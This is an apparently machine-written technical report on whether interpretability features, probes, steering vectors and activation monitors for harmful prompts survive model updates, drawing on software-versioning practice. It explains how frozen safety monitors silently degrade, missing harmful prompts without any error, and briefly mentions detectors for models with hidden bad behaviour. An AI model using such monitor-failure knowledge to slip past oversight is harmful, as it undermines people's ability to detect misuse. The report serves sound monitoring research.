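# Interpretability features as stable interfaces across model versions

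## Features, model versions and what an interface must promise

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and predicts the next piece of text. Interpretability researchers study what these numbers represent. They have found that many concepts, such as a language, a sentiment or a harmful request, correspond to particular directions in the space of those numbers. Developers have begun to use these directions to build tools, such as monitors that flag dangerous prompts and controls that stop a chatbot from slipping into Chinese halfway through an English answer. Each tool depends on the internals of one particular model, but developers soon compress models, train them further or replace them.

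In software, an interface is the part of a component that other programs may rely on, and engineers expect it to stay the same while the rest of the component changes. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents the directions it published for the Qwen models as "reusable representation-level interfaces". *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes an "implicit contract" in which anyone who leaves a monitor in place while the underlying model changes assumes that the numbers the monitor reads will keep their meaning. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends largely on what exactly is expected to stay the same.

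### Activations and directions

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, each layer computes a vector of numbers, the activation. Its length is the model's width: 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a running sum known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer ℓ as

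h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ. Attention (Attn) moves information between tokens. The MLP transforms each token's vector separately, starting from h′_ℓ, the stream with the attention output added. Each layer only adds to the stream, so what an early layer adds can still be present many layers later.

Individual coordinates of the residual stream rarely mean anything, because no operation in the stream singles out its axes. One could rotate the whole space, rotate the surrounding weights to match, and keep the same computation. Two models trained separately could therefore compute the same thing but represent it along entirely different axes.

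In this report, a feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one concept or pattern. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation h is roughly a weighted sum of such directions, h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, and the dot product φ·h measures how strongly the concept behind φ is present. A model may have many more features than dimensions, with the features at nearly right angles to one another. Researchers call this superposition.

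The linear representation hypothesis holds for some concepts and fails for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including models that represent the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit sums along a spiral. It also argues that a claim about a linear feature has a definite meaning only for a given model, location in that model, definition of the feature and dataset. One example is a small model that had learned the board game Othello. Linear classifiers on its activations distinguished black stones from white ones with 62% to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the categories were "my stone" and "your stone". The survey adds that, unlike in physics, the object of study changes whenever a developer releases a new model.

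### Dictionaries, probes and steering vectors

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, finds directions without anyone naming the concepts first. It is a small network that researchers train on a large sample of activations from one place in one model. Its encoder computes a strength for every entry in a long list, and its decoder adds the matching directions back together:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

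Training pushes the reconstruction ĥ towards the original h, while a sparsity rule σ holds most entries of z at zero. The full list of directions is called the dictionary, and each numbered entry, with its direction and its own rule for switching on, is called a latent. The TopK rule keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU rule, which gives each latent a threshold and keeps a value only if it exceeds that threshold. For Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the Qwen Team trained dictionaries separately for each of the model's 36 layers. Each dictionary has about 65,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time.

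In a toy case, activations have two numbers, and three latents have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with encoder rows equal to the directions and no offsets. The activation (1.2, 1.6) gives strengths of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the third latent, and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds the activation exactly. JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.95 does the same. If an update turns the activation by about 16 degrees, to (1.6, 1.2), the strengths become 1.6, 1.2 and 1.92. The third latent still fires under TopK because its strength is the largest, but no latent fires under JumpReLU because all three strengths are below 1.95.

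A linear probe is trained on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, to learn a weight vector w and an offset b. Its score for an activation x is w·x + b, and a monitor flags the activation when the score reaches a threshold T. With w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and T = 1, the activation (1.5, 0.5) scores 2 and is flagged. Adding (1, 2), a step at right angles to w, leaves the score at 2. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that a probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along w, so a model update can move activations a long way at right angles to w without changing the score.

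Papers in this literature often evaluate a probe by its AUROC and its operating point, and a probe can do well on one and poorly on the other. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The operating point is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless prompts flagged) and the true-positive rate (the share of harmful prompts flagged) at the threshold the user chose.

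To change behaviour, one adds a direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. With h = (1, 2), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, adding αv to h gives (4, 6) and raises the dot product with v from 2.2 to 7.2. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation over prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average over matched prompts that it answers. Barez and colleagues report that this "refusal vector" strongly affects refusals, though its construction and interpretation vary across models.

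A latent's direction can also serve as v. When a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into an English answer, the Qwen Team found that latent 6159 was highly active and interpreted it as representing Chinese text. They suppressed it, and the Chinese disappeared. Amplifying latent 36398 shifted the continuation of a modern Chinese story towards a classical literary style. From here on, "handle" means any latent, probe or steering vector that outside code or people rely on. Latent 6159 would become one if someone wrote its number into a production system.

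### What the user of a handle relies on

Such a user might be relying on any of at least six things: the handle's index, its label, its direction, the inputs on which it fires, its threshold, and the effect of adding it to an activation. Not every handle has all six; a probe, for example, has no dictionary index. They are easy to confuse because they all stay fixed as long as the model doesn't change.

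The index is the most brittle identifier, because nothing in SAE training fixes the order of the latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) notes that two training runs may produce the same dictionary under different numbering. A program that suppresses latent 6159 would then suppress a different feature, even though the dictionary had replicated perfectly.

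A latent's label can change even when the latent does not. Another language model usually writes the label by summarising the texts on which the latent fires most strongly, so a new labelling model or a new sample of texts can produce different wording. A label can also still sound right after the latent has changed, which seems more worrying. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic explanations of the latents could still score well, although few of the latents reappeared from one training run to the next. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that the latent survived.

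A direction can shift between model versions with little harm to a probe's performance. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes' AUROC on the same family of test prompts changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A provider who had promised to keep that direction within ten degrees would have had to report a failure in every case, even though the probes still ranked prompts about as well as before.

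Even within an SAE, when a latent fires is separate from the direction it points in. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) explains that the decoder column gives the direction, while the matching encoder row acts as the detector. The detector can miss inputs it should catch. In what Barez and colleagues describe as feature absorption, a latent for words starting with S fails to fire on "short" because a narrower latent for "short" has taken over part of its direction. The firing rule can also change while the weights stay the same. Some SAEs train under a rule that picks the strongest values across a batch of inputs, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) notes that developers replace this rule with a single global threshold after training.

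Of the things a monitor depends on, the threshold probably matters most in daily use. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds so that probes would flag 1% of harmless prompts, then froze the probes and thresholds and swapped in updated models. In the worst of 18 main comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore AUROC stay the same, but harmless prompts that were just below the threshold are now above it.

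One cannot infer the effect of adding a latent's direction from what the latent fires on. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave latents of Google's Gemma-2 models an input score for what they fire on and an output score for the effect of adding them, and found that latents rarely score high on both. Latent 9508 in layer 8 fires reliably on the word "primary", but adding a little of it has no visible effect and adding a lot makes the model repeat "school". Latent 8827 in layer 22 has an input score of zero, yet adding it at the right strength produces fluent sentences about hair. These measurements are on fixed models, so they do not show that an update can change one behaviour without the other, but they do mean that a test of reading cannot replace a test of steering.

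### Kinds of version change

A model can change in very different ways. The table orders these changes roughly by how disruptive they are. It also gives the model's shape before and after each change, because a stored direction can be used only if the new activations have the same number of dimensions.

| Kind of change | Example | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dictionary, same model | SAE on GPT-2 retrained from another random start | same | same |
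| Quantisation | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 4 bits per weight | same | same |
| Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B to its chat version | same | same |
| Next release | Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | same | same |
| Next release | Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 36 to 32 | 4,096 in both |
| Training from scratch, same design | a second run from another random start | same | same |
| Another size | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-8B | 28 to 36 | 2,048 to 4,096 |

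Retraining a dictionary doesn't change the model, so it can affect the dictionary's latents but not a probe or steering vector fitted directly on the activations. Deciding whether a latent has survived retraining requires a definition of "the same latent". Gerasimov and colleagues count two latents as a match when the cosine between their directions is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees or less. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are usually almost at right angles.

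Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, which changes every weight slightly. Fine-tuning continues training on new data. Tsatsos compared activations on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. Checkpoints trained with reinforcement learning alone had activations with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 or higher to those of their base models. After distillation, here meaning further training on text written by a stronger reasoning model, the similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96. Because "fine-tuned" covers both kinds of training, the owner of a probe learns very little from a vendor's note that a model "has been fine-tuned".

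Releases are even harder to place, because you can't tell from a version number how much of the old model remains. Shire and Kim could run their frozen probes from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, from Mistral v0.1 to v0.2 and from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, because the layer count and width stayed the same. They had to leave out the step from Gemma-2 to Gemma-3 because the width changed. Some releases also change the model's input. Llama-3.1's chat format adds a default block of system text, and Mistral v0.3 changed the tokeniser, so the same prompt becomes a different sequence of tokens.

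In the three closest pairs between the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 dictionaries, the models have the same published width, but the layer count falls from 28 to 24, 36 to 32, and 48 to 40. Because the widths match, a direction from layer 20 of the old model will load into layer 20 of the new one without the error that a width mismatch would cause, even though that layer is at a different relative depth.

A model trained from scratch may have the same shape as its predecessor, but its axes need not match. How well features carry over then depends on universality, the claim that separately trained models learn the same features. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which models converge on similar computations, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge, and judge the strong form less well supported. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built detectors for models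 with hidden bad behaviour. Tsatsos reports that the detectors' directions carried over between such models only when the models shared a base model. If the width also changes, a frozen direction cannot be applied until someone builds a translation between the two models.

For probes, Duan turns this question into an experiment. A probe is fitted on the activations of model M at layer ℓ and frozen. M is then updated to give a model M′ with the same architecture and tokeniser, and the frozen probe's performance on the same held-out examples is compared between the two models. Before the full run, Duan defined failure as a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more, or a final value below 0.70. A second probe, fitted afresh on M′, is the control. If it works where the frozen one fails, the information is still in the model but has moved. Duan found that this was usually the case after fine-tuning. If the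 fresh probe fails too, the information may be gone, or may no longer be encoded linearly.

The same design extends to latents and steering vectors, but the tester also has to say beforehand which of six properties should survive, and within what tolerance: the handle's index, label, direction, firing inputs, threshold and effect. The test then shows which of these still hold without refitting, for a given handle and a given kind of change.

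## How software keeps interfaces stable

A test can show that a handle broke when a model changed, but not who was responsible for keeping it working or whether anyone should have relied on it. Programmers have faced these questions for more than fifty years, because almost every program depends on code that someone else can change.

### Hiding what is likely to change

In the early 1970s, programmers usually gave each processing step in a program its own module. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, proposed dividing programs by design decisions instead. In this approach, called information hiding, each module hides one decision that is likely to change, and other modules use that module only through an interface that reveals as little as possible about the decision.

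Parnas's example was a small indexing program. It reads lines of text, produces every rotation of each line so that each word comes first once, sorts the rotations and prints them. In the conventional design, the modules for these steps work directly on the same stored characters, so a programmer who changes how the characters are stored has to change every module. In Parnas's design, one module stores the lines, and the others call its functions to get a particular character of a particular word. A programmer can change the storage format by rewriting only that module.

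A language model has a narrow interface of this kind, which takes in text and returns probabilities for the next token. A probe bypasses this interface and reads the model's activations directly, much as the sorting module reads stored data in the conventional design. By Parnas's criterion, a designer would want to hide how activations are arranged, because this may differ between training runs.

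### Version numbers, deprecation and contract tests

Interfaces do change eventually, and maintainers usually warn their users through version numbers. The best-known convention is semantic versioning, which Tom Preston-Werner, a founder of GitHub, wrote down around 2010. Under SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, maintainers must first declare a public API (application programming interface), meaning the functions and behaviours that other programs may use. Each release then has a three-part number such as 3.1.0:

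- Maintainers raise the first part, the major version, when they make an incompatible change to the API.
- They raise the second part, the minor version, when they add something compatible.
- They raise the third part, the patch version, when they fix a bug compatibly.

While the major version is 0, anything may change at any time. Once maintainers release a version, they may never change its contents, even to fix a mistake.

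These numbers let a developer state a dependency as a range. In SemVer's example, a program named Firetruck uses a feature that first appeared in version 3.1.0 of a package named Ladder. Firetruck's developer can safely accept any version of Ladder from 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0. This works only because Ladder has a declared API. Nobody has declared which of a language model's internals are public, so a version number such as "Llama-3.1" doesn't help the owner of a probe.

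Maintainers can warn users before removing a function by marking it as deprecated in a minor release, leaving it working, and deleting it only in a later major release. Under SemVer, at least one minor release should include the warning before the deletion, so that users have time to update their code.

A version number records only what the maintainers believe about their change, and a contract test checks that belief. The team that depends on a component writes a test that specifies the requests it makes and the answers it needs, and the component's maintainers run the test before each release. For example, a mailing program might need postcodes as text so that leading zeros survive. If an update starts returning them as numbers, the test fails before any letters are misaddressed. However, a contract test covers only the dependencies someone thought to write down.

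Users usually depend on many more behaviours than an interface's documentation promises. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, found that even trivial changes to core libraries caused failures in distant systems. This led to a rule of thumb called Hyrum's law, which says that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, documented or not. If a function happens to return names in alphabetical order, some caller will rely on that order instead of sorting them. Users also come to rely on a component's speed and its bugs.

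How much of a model Hyrum's law covers depends on how people access the model. Customers of a hosted model generally see only its output. Anyone who downloads open weights can observe every activation at every layer, so users could come to depend on any of them. But the law applies only when there are many users, and few systems probably depend on the activations of any one open model so far.

### Breaking changes in Java libraries

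Two large studies of Maven Central, the main public repository of Java libraries, measured how well maintainers keep to these rules. In *Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository*, Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017) analysed a July 2011 snapshot with 22,205 libraries. They compared successive releases using Clirr, a tool that lists changes to a library's public functions and data types. They counted a change as breaking if an already compiled program might no longer link to the new version, for example because a function it calls was removed.

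The study found that minor releases broke compatibility as often as major ones and that maintainers applied deprecation tags improperly. Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Bad?*, repeated the analysis with a new method, first on the 2011 snapshot and then on one that ran to September 2018. The table gives the share of upgrades with at least one breaking change.

| Type of upgrade | Raemaekers and colleagues, to 2011 | Ochoa and colleagues, to 2011 | Ochoa and colleagues, to 2018 |
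|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 35.8% | 72.7% | 61.8% |
| Minor | 35.7% | about 50% | 37.9% |
| Patch | 23.8% | 24.2% | 14.6% |
| Minor and patch together | 29.0% | 30.5% | 20.1% |
| Upgrades analysed | 80,589 | 11,384 | 119,879 |

Running the new method on the old snapshot separates the effect of the method from the effect of time. Ochoa and colleagues kept only libraries that at least one outside project used. They ignored changes to code that developers had marked as unstable, and they replaced Clirr, whose development had stopped in 2005, with a more accurate tool. With this method, they found that major releases broke compatibility about twice as often as the original study had reported, and clearly more often than minor ones.

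The combined rate for minor and patch releases hardly changed, partly by chance. Patch releases, which break compatibility least often, make up 76% of that group in the filtered sample and 56% in the original. With the original mix, the new rates would give a combined rate of about 36%. The drop to 20.1% in the last column came with the later years. In the longer dataset, the yearly rate for minor and patch releases fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

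Still, Raemaekers and colleagues concluded that breaking changes are widespread even where the rules forbid them, while Ochoa and colleagues stress that 83.4% of upgrades comply. That figure is a little inflated, because every major release and every release numbered below 1.0 complies automatically. The 20.1% figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to accept an update without reviewing it.

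Their estimates of the damage from breaking changes also differ, but are compatible. Raemaekers and colleagues inserted breaking changes one at a time into the old version of a library, recompiled the programs that used it, and counted an average of 18.7 compilation errors per change. Ochoa and colleagues checked a random sample of 15,701 cases in which a program depended on a library that had a newer release, and found that 7.9% of the programs would break if they upgraded. The average number of errors can be high because a few changes affect heavily used functions. Most programs were unaffected because they did not use the part that had changed, and those that did use it usually broke. A probe is similarly unaffected when an update moves activations at right angles to its weight vector.

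Neither study counted changes in behaviour. If a function still exists but returns something different, the program links without an error and then behaves incorrectly. Ochoa and colleagues cite work by Mostafa and colleagues, who found behavioural incompatibilities in 76.5% of the releases they examined. A frozen probe has the same kind of risk, because it can keep returning scores that no longer mean anything. The one-in-five rate from Maven is therefore probably too optimistic for a probe's owner, even setting aside the differences between libraries and models.

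### The Linux kernel's two policies

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Ordinary programs use system calls, the kernel's outward interface, to do things like open files or send data. Drivers, which are code for operating particular devices, run inside the kernel and call its internal functions. The Linux developers treat these two interfaces in opposite ways.

Linux kernel developers follow a "no regressions" rule for ordinary programs that run on the kernel. If a kernel update breaks something for a user, the developers must fix the kernel or revert the change, and may not tell the user to update the other program instead. The Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions* collects the reasons that Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, has given for the rule over the years. He wants people to be able to upgrade without fear, because otherwise they will avoid new kernels. The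 rule also ended a cycle in which fixing the suspend function on one machine broke it on another, so the system never became reliable.

Linux kernel development comes close to adopting Hyrum's law as policy, because a change is judged by whether it breaks a user's work, whatever the documentation says. In 2019 Torvalds reverted a change that had no bug in it, because the better disk access it produced had exposed an old fault elsewhere and made an upgrade fail for a user. In a 2011 dispute over a tracepoint, a hook for observing the kernel at work, Torvalds wrote "It's clearly NOT an internal tracepoint" on the grounds that the measuring tool powertop used it.

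The rule still lets developers change any behaviour that nobody notices, and Torvalds allows exceptions for grave security holes and for regressions that users report only years later. Developers also sometimes keep an interface's format after removing the information it provided. For example, several fields in a file that describes running processes now always contain zero, because the kernel no longer has the information or should no longer reveal it, but programs that read the file still work.

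Linux kernel developers change internal interfaces whenever they see a reason to. *The Linux Kernel Driver Interface* (Kroah-Hartman, 2004) explains that they find bugs and better designs, and that some security problems can only be fixed by reworking an internal interface. Developers reworked the internal USB functions at least three times, and one of those changes let almost all USB devices run at their maximum speed. If the old interface had been guaranteed, volunteers would have had to maintain it alongside the new one, and developers writing new drivers might have used the faulty version by accident.

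In return for this freedom, whoever changes an internal function must also repair every driver in the main kernel source that calls it. People who keep a driver elsewhere have to update it themselves. Kroah-Hartman advises them to get the driver into the main source, arguing that what they want is "a stable running driver" and not a stable interface.

### Which of the two a model's activations resemble

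There is a strong case that activations are internals, because nobody designs or documents their layout, and training can result in any arrangement that produces good outputs. Kroah-Hartman points out that compiling the same kernel source with a different compiler or different options changes how data is laid out in memory, so a driver compiled for one build may fail on the next. Two training runs of the same model design can differ far more than two such builds. A developer who promised to keep every direction in place also could not freely change the width, the number of layers or the training data, unless training itself held the old directions fixed.

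Torvalds's test leads to the opposite conclusion because it depends on what people use. The Qwen Team, for example, published its dictionaries for others to build on. If an update breaks a company's monitor for harmful prompts, the company has lost something that worked, even if activations were always internal.

Even if a provider accepted that argument, it would struggle to apply the Linux rule. The rule depends on users noticing regressions and complaining about them. Torvalds compares an unnoticed regression to a tree that falls in an empty forest. Users will notice if a monitor starts blocking harmless prompts, but if it starts missing harmful ones, there is no error message, and the people who sent those prompts have no reason to report it. The provider also couldn't fix a regression the way kernel developers often can, by reverting the one change that caused it. A retrained model has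 no single change to revert, so the provider would have to go back to the entire previous version.

A probe looks most like a driver, so it matters in practice who maintains it. A provider that trains a model and runs its own monitors on it can follow the kernel developers' practice and refit every monitor as part of each release. Someone who fits a probe to another organisation's open weights is more like a driver author working outside the main kernel source. Broken probes are harder to detect than broken drivers, because the compiler flags many of the drivers that no longer fit when a kernel function's interface changes, while a probe's owner has to check for the damage.

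### Undeclared consumers and entanglement

Machine learning makes it harder to know who depends on a component and to change one part of a system without affecting the rest. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes both problems from experience at Google. Technical debt is the future maintenance a team takes on when it builds something quickly.

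An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. For example, one team might write its model's predictions to a shared log, and another team's system might start reading them. When the first team improves its model, the second team's system can fail for no visible reason. One remedy is to restrict access so that every consumer has to register. The provider of a hosted model can do this for activations because only its own staff can reach them. An organisation that publishes open weights has no such control, so it cannot list the probes that its next release will affect.

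Entanglement means that no input to a learned system is independent of the others, which the paper sums up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input shifts, the weights learned for all the others may no longer be right. Improving an input can also make the model worse, because a model trained on a badly calibrated signal learns to compensate for the error and keeps compensating after someone silently corrects the signal. A probe's threshold has the same weakness, as Shire and Kim showed with frozen thresholds.

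Sculley and colleagues discuss giving consumers a versioned copy of a signal, which stays fixed until the consumers have checked the new version. However, the copy goes stale, and someone has to maintain several versions at once.

### Snapshots and retirements

Model providers now do something similar with whole models. Anthropic puts a date in the names of many Claude models, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, so that customers can keep requesting one fixed snapshot while newer models appear. Like a released version under SemVer, the snapshot is not altered, but it eventually becomes unavailable.

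According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers on September 30, 2026 that this snapshot would retire on November 30, and recommended claude-sonnet-5-5 as its replacement. Claude Opus 4.1, which has the date August 5, 2025 in its name, had a retirement date of August 5, 2026. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, and warns that dates can differ on cloud platforms. Requests to a model fail after its retirement date. This is inconvenient, but developers can see the failure, whereas they might miss a silent switch to a different model under the same name.

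The notice period works like a deprecation warning, but the policy has no equivalent of major and minor versions. Anthropic recommends a replacement without classifying it as compatible, and advises customers to test their applications on newer models well before the deadline. Customers do not receive activations, so they can test only the model's outputs. Any monitor that reads the model's internals also has to move to the replacement, and the provider has to check that it still works.

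Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers then lose access to models they were using for ongoing or comparative work. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, published after that model was retired on January 5, 2026, repeats the company's commitment to preserve the weights of its models. Preserved weights would let researchers rerun an old probe later, but only if they had access to the weights.

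Open weights do not expire in this way. A team that has downloaded a model can keep its probes working as long as it keeps the files and the software to run them. But it cannot adopt the next release without rechecking, and perhaps refitting, every probe. SemVer calls this situation version lock.

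## Whether retraining the dictionary gives back the same features

A team can keep its model fixed and still lose the features it depends on, because the dictionary is versioned separately. Someone might retrain an SAE to add latents, use more data or fix a bug in the training code. Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed, and different seeds can produce different dictionaries even with the same model and data. After retraining, a handle that refers to a latent keeps working only if the new dictionary also contains that latent.

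### When two latents count as the same

The order of the latents is arbitrary, so any comparison has to begin by pairing them up. Researchers usually do this using the cosine similarity between decoder vectors. Best matching pairs each old latent with the most similar new one, even if several old latents share a partner. One-to-one matching allows each new latent only one partner and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity.

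Suppose old latents A and B have cosines of 0.95 and 0.80 with new latent X, and of 0.20 and 0.30 with new latent Y. Best matching pairs both A and B with X, so both count as recovered. One-to-one matching pairs A with X and B with Y, because that gives the highest total cosine, and B counts as lost because its cosine with Y is only 0.30. For dictionaries of equal size, the choice makes little difference in practice. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules on the same SAEs, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 97.8%.

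The usual cutoff for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.7, or about 45 degrees. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) tested whether matches above this cutoff could be accidental. When one of two dictionaries was rotated at random, no pair reached 0.7. In the original dictionaries, the median correlation between a latent's activation strengths and its partner's was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-most-similar latent. A latent that passes the cutoff therefore usually detects the same thing as its partner.

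However, a latent that matches its predecessor after each retraining does not necessarily match the original. If it turns by 45 degrees in one retraining and by another 45 degrees in the next, both steps pass the test, yet the final direction may be at right angles to the first. Comparing the latent in each dictionary version with the original would reveal this drift.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter rule. They match the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This rule also tests the encoder, which detects the feature, while comparing only decoder vectors does not. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this count along with the average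 best cosine similarity and the share of latents whose best match is above 0.7. Results from different papers are hard to compare without knowing which of these measures each one used.

### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. On Pythia-160M, the overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents or more latents active at a time, and rose with longer training.

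*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a better result for ordinary SAEs, which learned similar features when trained on GPT-2 with different seeds. These SAEs used the ReLU rule, which keeps every positive strength and relies on a penalty to make the strengths sparse. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with this rule than with TopK. But Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained only to preserve the model's final output learned quite different features from each seed, presumably because many sets of directions can lead to the same output.

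Comparing two SAEs can't show whether every latent is somewhat unreliable or only some are. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the latents in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each of the others, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013), so some latents must be much more likely to reappear than others.

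Gerasimov and colleagues measured this for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. They took one SAE as the anchor and estimated the reappearance probability of each of its latents as the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

The average was about 0.75, but the distribution has two peaks, with many latents reappearing in nearly every SAE and a smaller group in almost none. The paper calls a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the SAEs (here, 91 or more of the 95) and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. It gives two sets of figures for this setting, one with 45% of latents stable and 8% unstable, the other with 52% stable and 10% unstable.

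These differences matter most for tools that use several latents. Suppose a monitor fails if any of its ten latents is missing. If each returns with probability 0.75, independently of the others, all ten return in about 6% of retrainings (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). This rises to about 60% at 0.95 each and about 90% at 0.99. Real latents may return or disappear together, which would change these numbers. Even so, a developer who picks ten latents without checking their stability should expect to lose at least one.

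Stability also varies between models and layers, without a simple pattern. In GPT-2, 22% of latents were unstable at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10, compared with 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B. Quadrupling the dictionary size reduced the unstable share to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. More training helped up to a point, but in the main GPT-2 setting about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

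### What the unstable latents contain

Unstable latents in GPT-2 mostly respond to spelling. Their automatic explanations describe patterns such as words that start with "wr" or contain "cran", while the explanations of stable latents describe phrases such as "so as to", reflexive pronouns or words about peace. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the explanations of unstable latents and 11.3% of the explanations of stable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the explanations, it correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

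To measure how much each group contributes, they set some latents to zero and passed the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents fire on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, against 0.44% for stable latents). Removing unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction and made next-token prediction only slightly worse, while removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage.

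This is reassuring for someone who wants a dictionary to describe a model's general behaviour, but less so for someone running a monitor. The test averages over ordinary web text, so a latent that fires only on a rare kind of dangerous request would hardly affect the average, even if a monitor depended on it entirely.

When a latent doesn't reappear after retraining, the new dictionary may still cover its direction. Gerasimov and colleagues suspected that SAEs from different runs use different axes to describe a shared region of activation space, just as two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper and still describe every point on it. For each run, they calculated the effective rank of the unstable latents' directions, which indicates how many dimensions a set of vectors uses. It was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and about 80% for stable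 ones. The main dimensions from one run also described the unstable latents of other runs well.

The effect also appeared in a toy dataset with 32 dimensions and 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in random directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds nearly always recovered the eighty. Latents for the twenty in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although every run found the plane itself.

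The paper acknowledges that this demonstrates one possible cause of instability and does not show that every unstable latent in a real model has that cause. The shared region in GPT-2 also has roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, so knowing it only slightly narrows down where a lost latent lies. In the toy dataset, by contrast, one could replace twenty unreliable handles with a single reliable one for the whole plane.

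### Predicting stability from a single run

People who download a published dictionary generally have only one training run to examine, and few could afford to train 95 more. Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability that can be measured in a single dictionary. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, each with 8,192 latents and a different seed. They labelled a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither. A simple classifier predicted the label from six measurements: how often the latent fires, how strongly it fires on average, how much the reconstruction worsens without it, the length of its encoder vector, its encoder offset, and its neighbour crowding (the average cosine between its direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary).

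The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869 with all six measurements, 0.816 with neighbour crowding alone, and 0.610 with firing frequency alone. Latents with close neighbours were more likely to return, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They had thought that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices.

This is hard to reconcile with the toy dataset of Gerasimov and colleagues, in which the features crowded into one plane were the unstable ones. Partners fired on the same tokens most reliably in the most crowded regions, so they appear to be real matches, not just directions that passed the cutoff because the region was crowded. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions occur where there are important concepts, which every run then finds. If so, shared planes like the one in the toy dataset probably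 aren't the main cause of instability in Pythia-70M.

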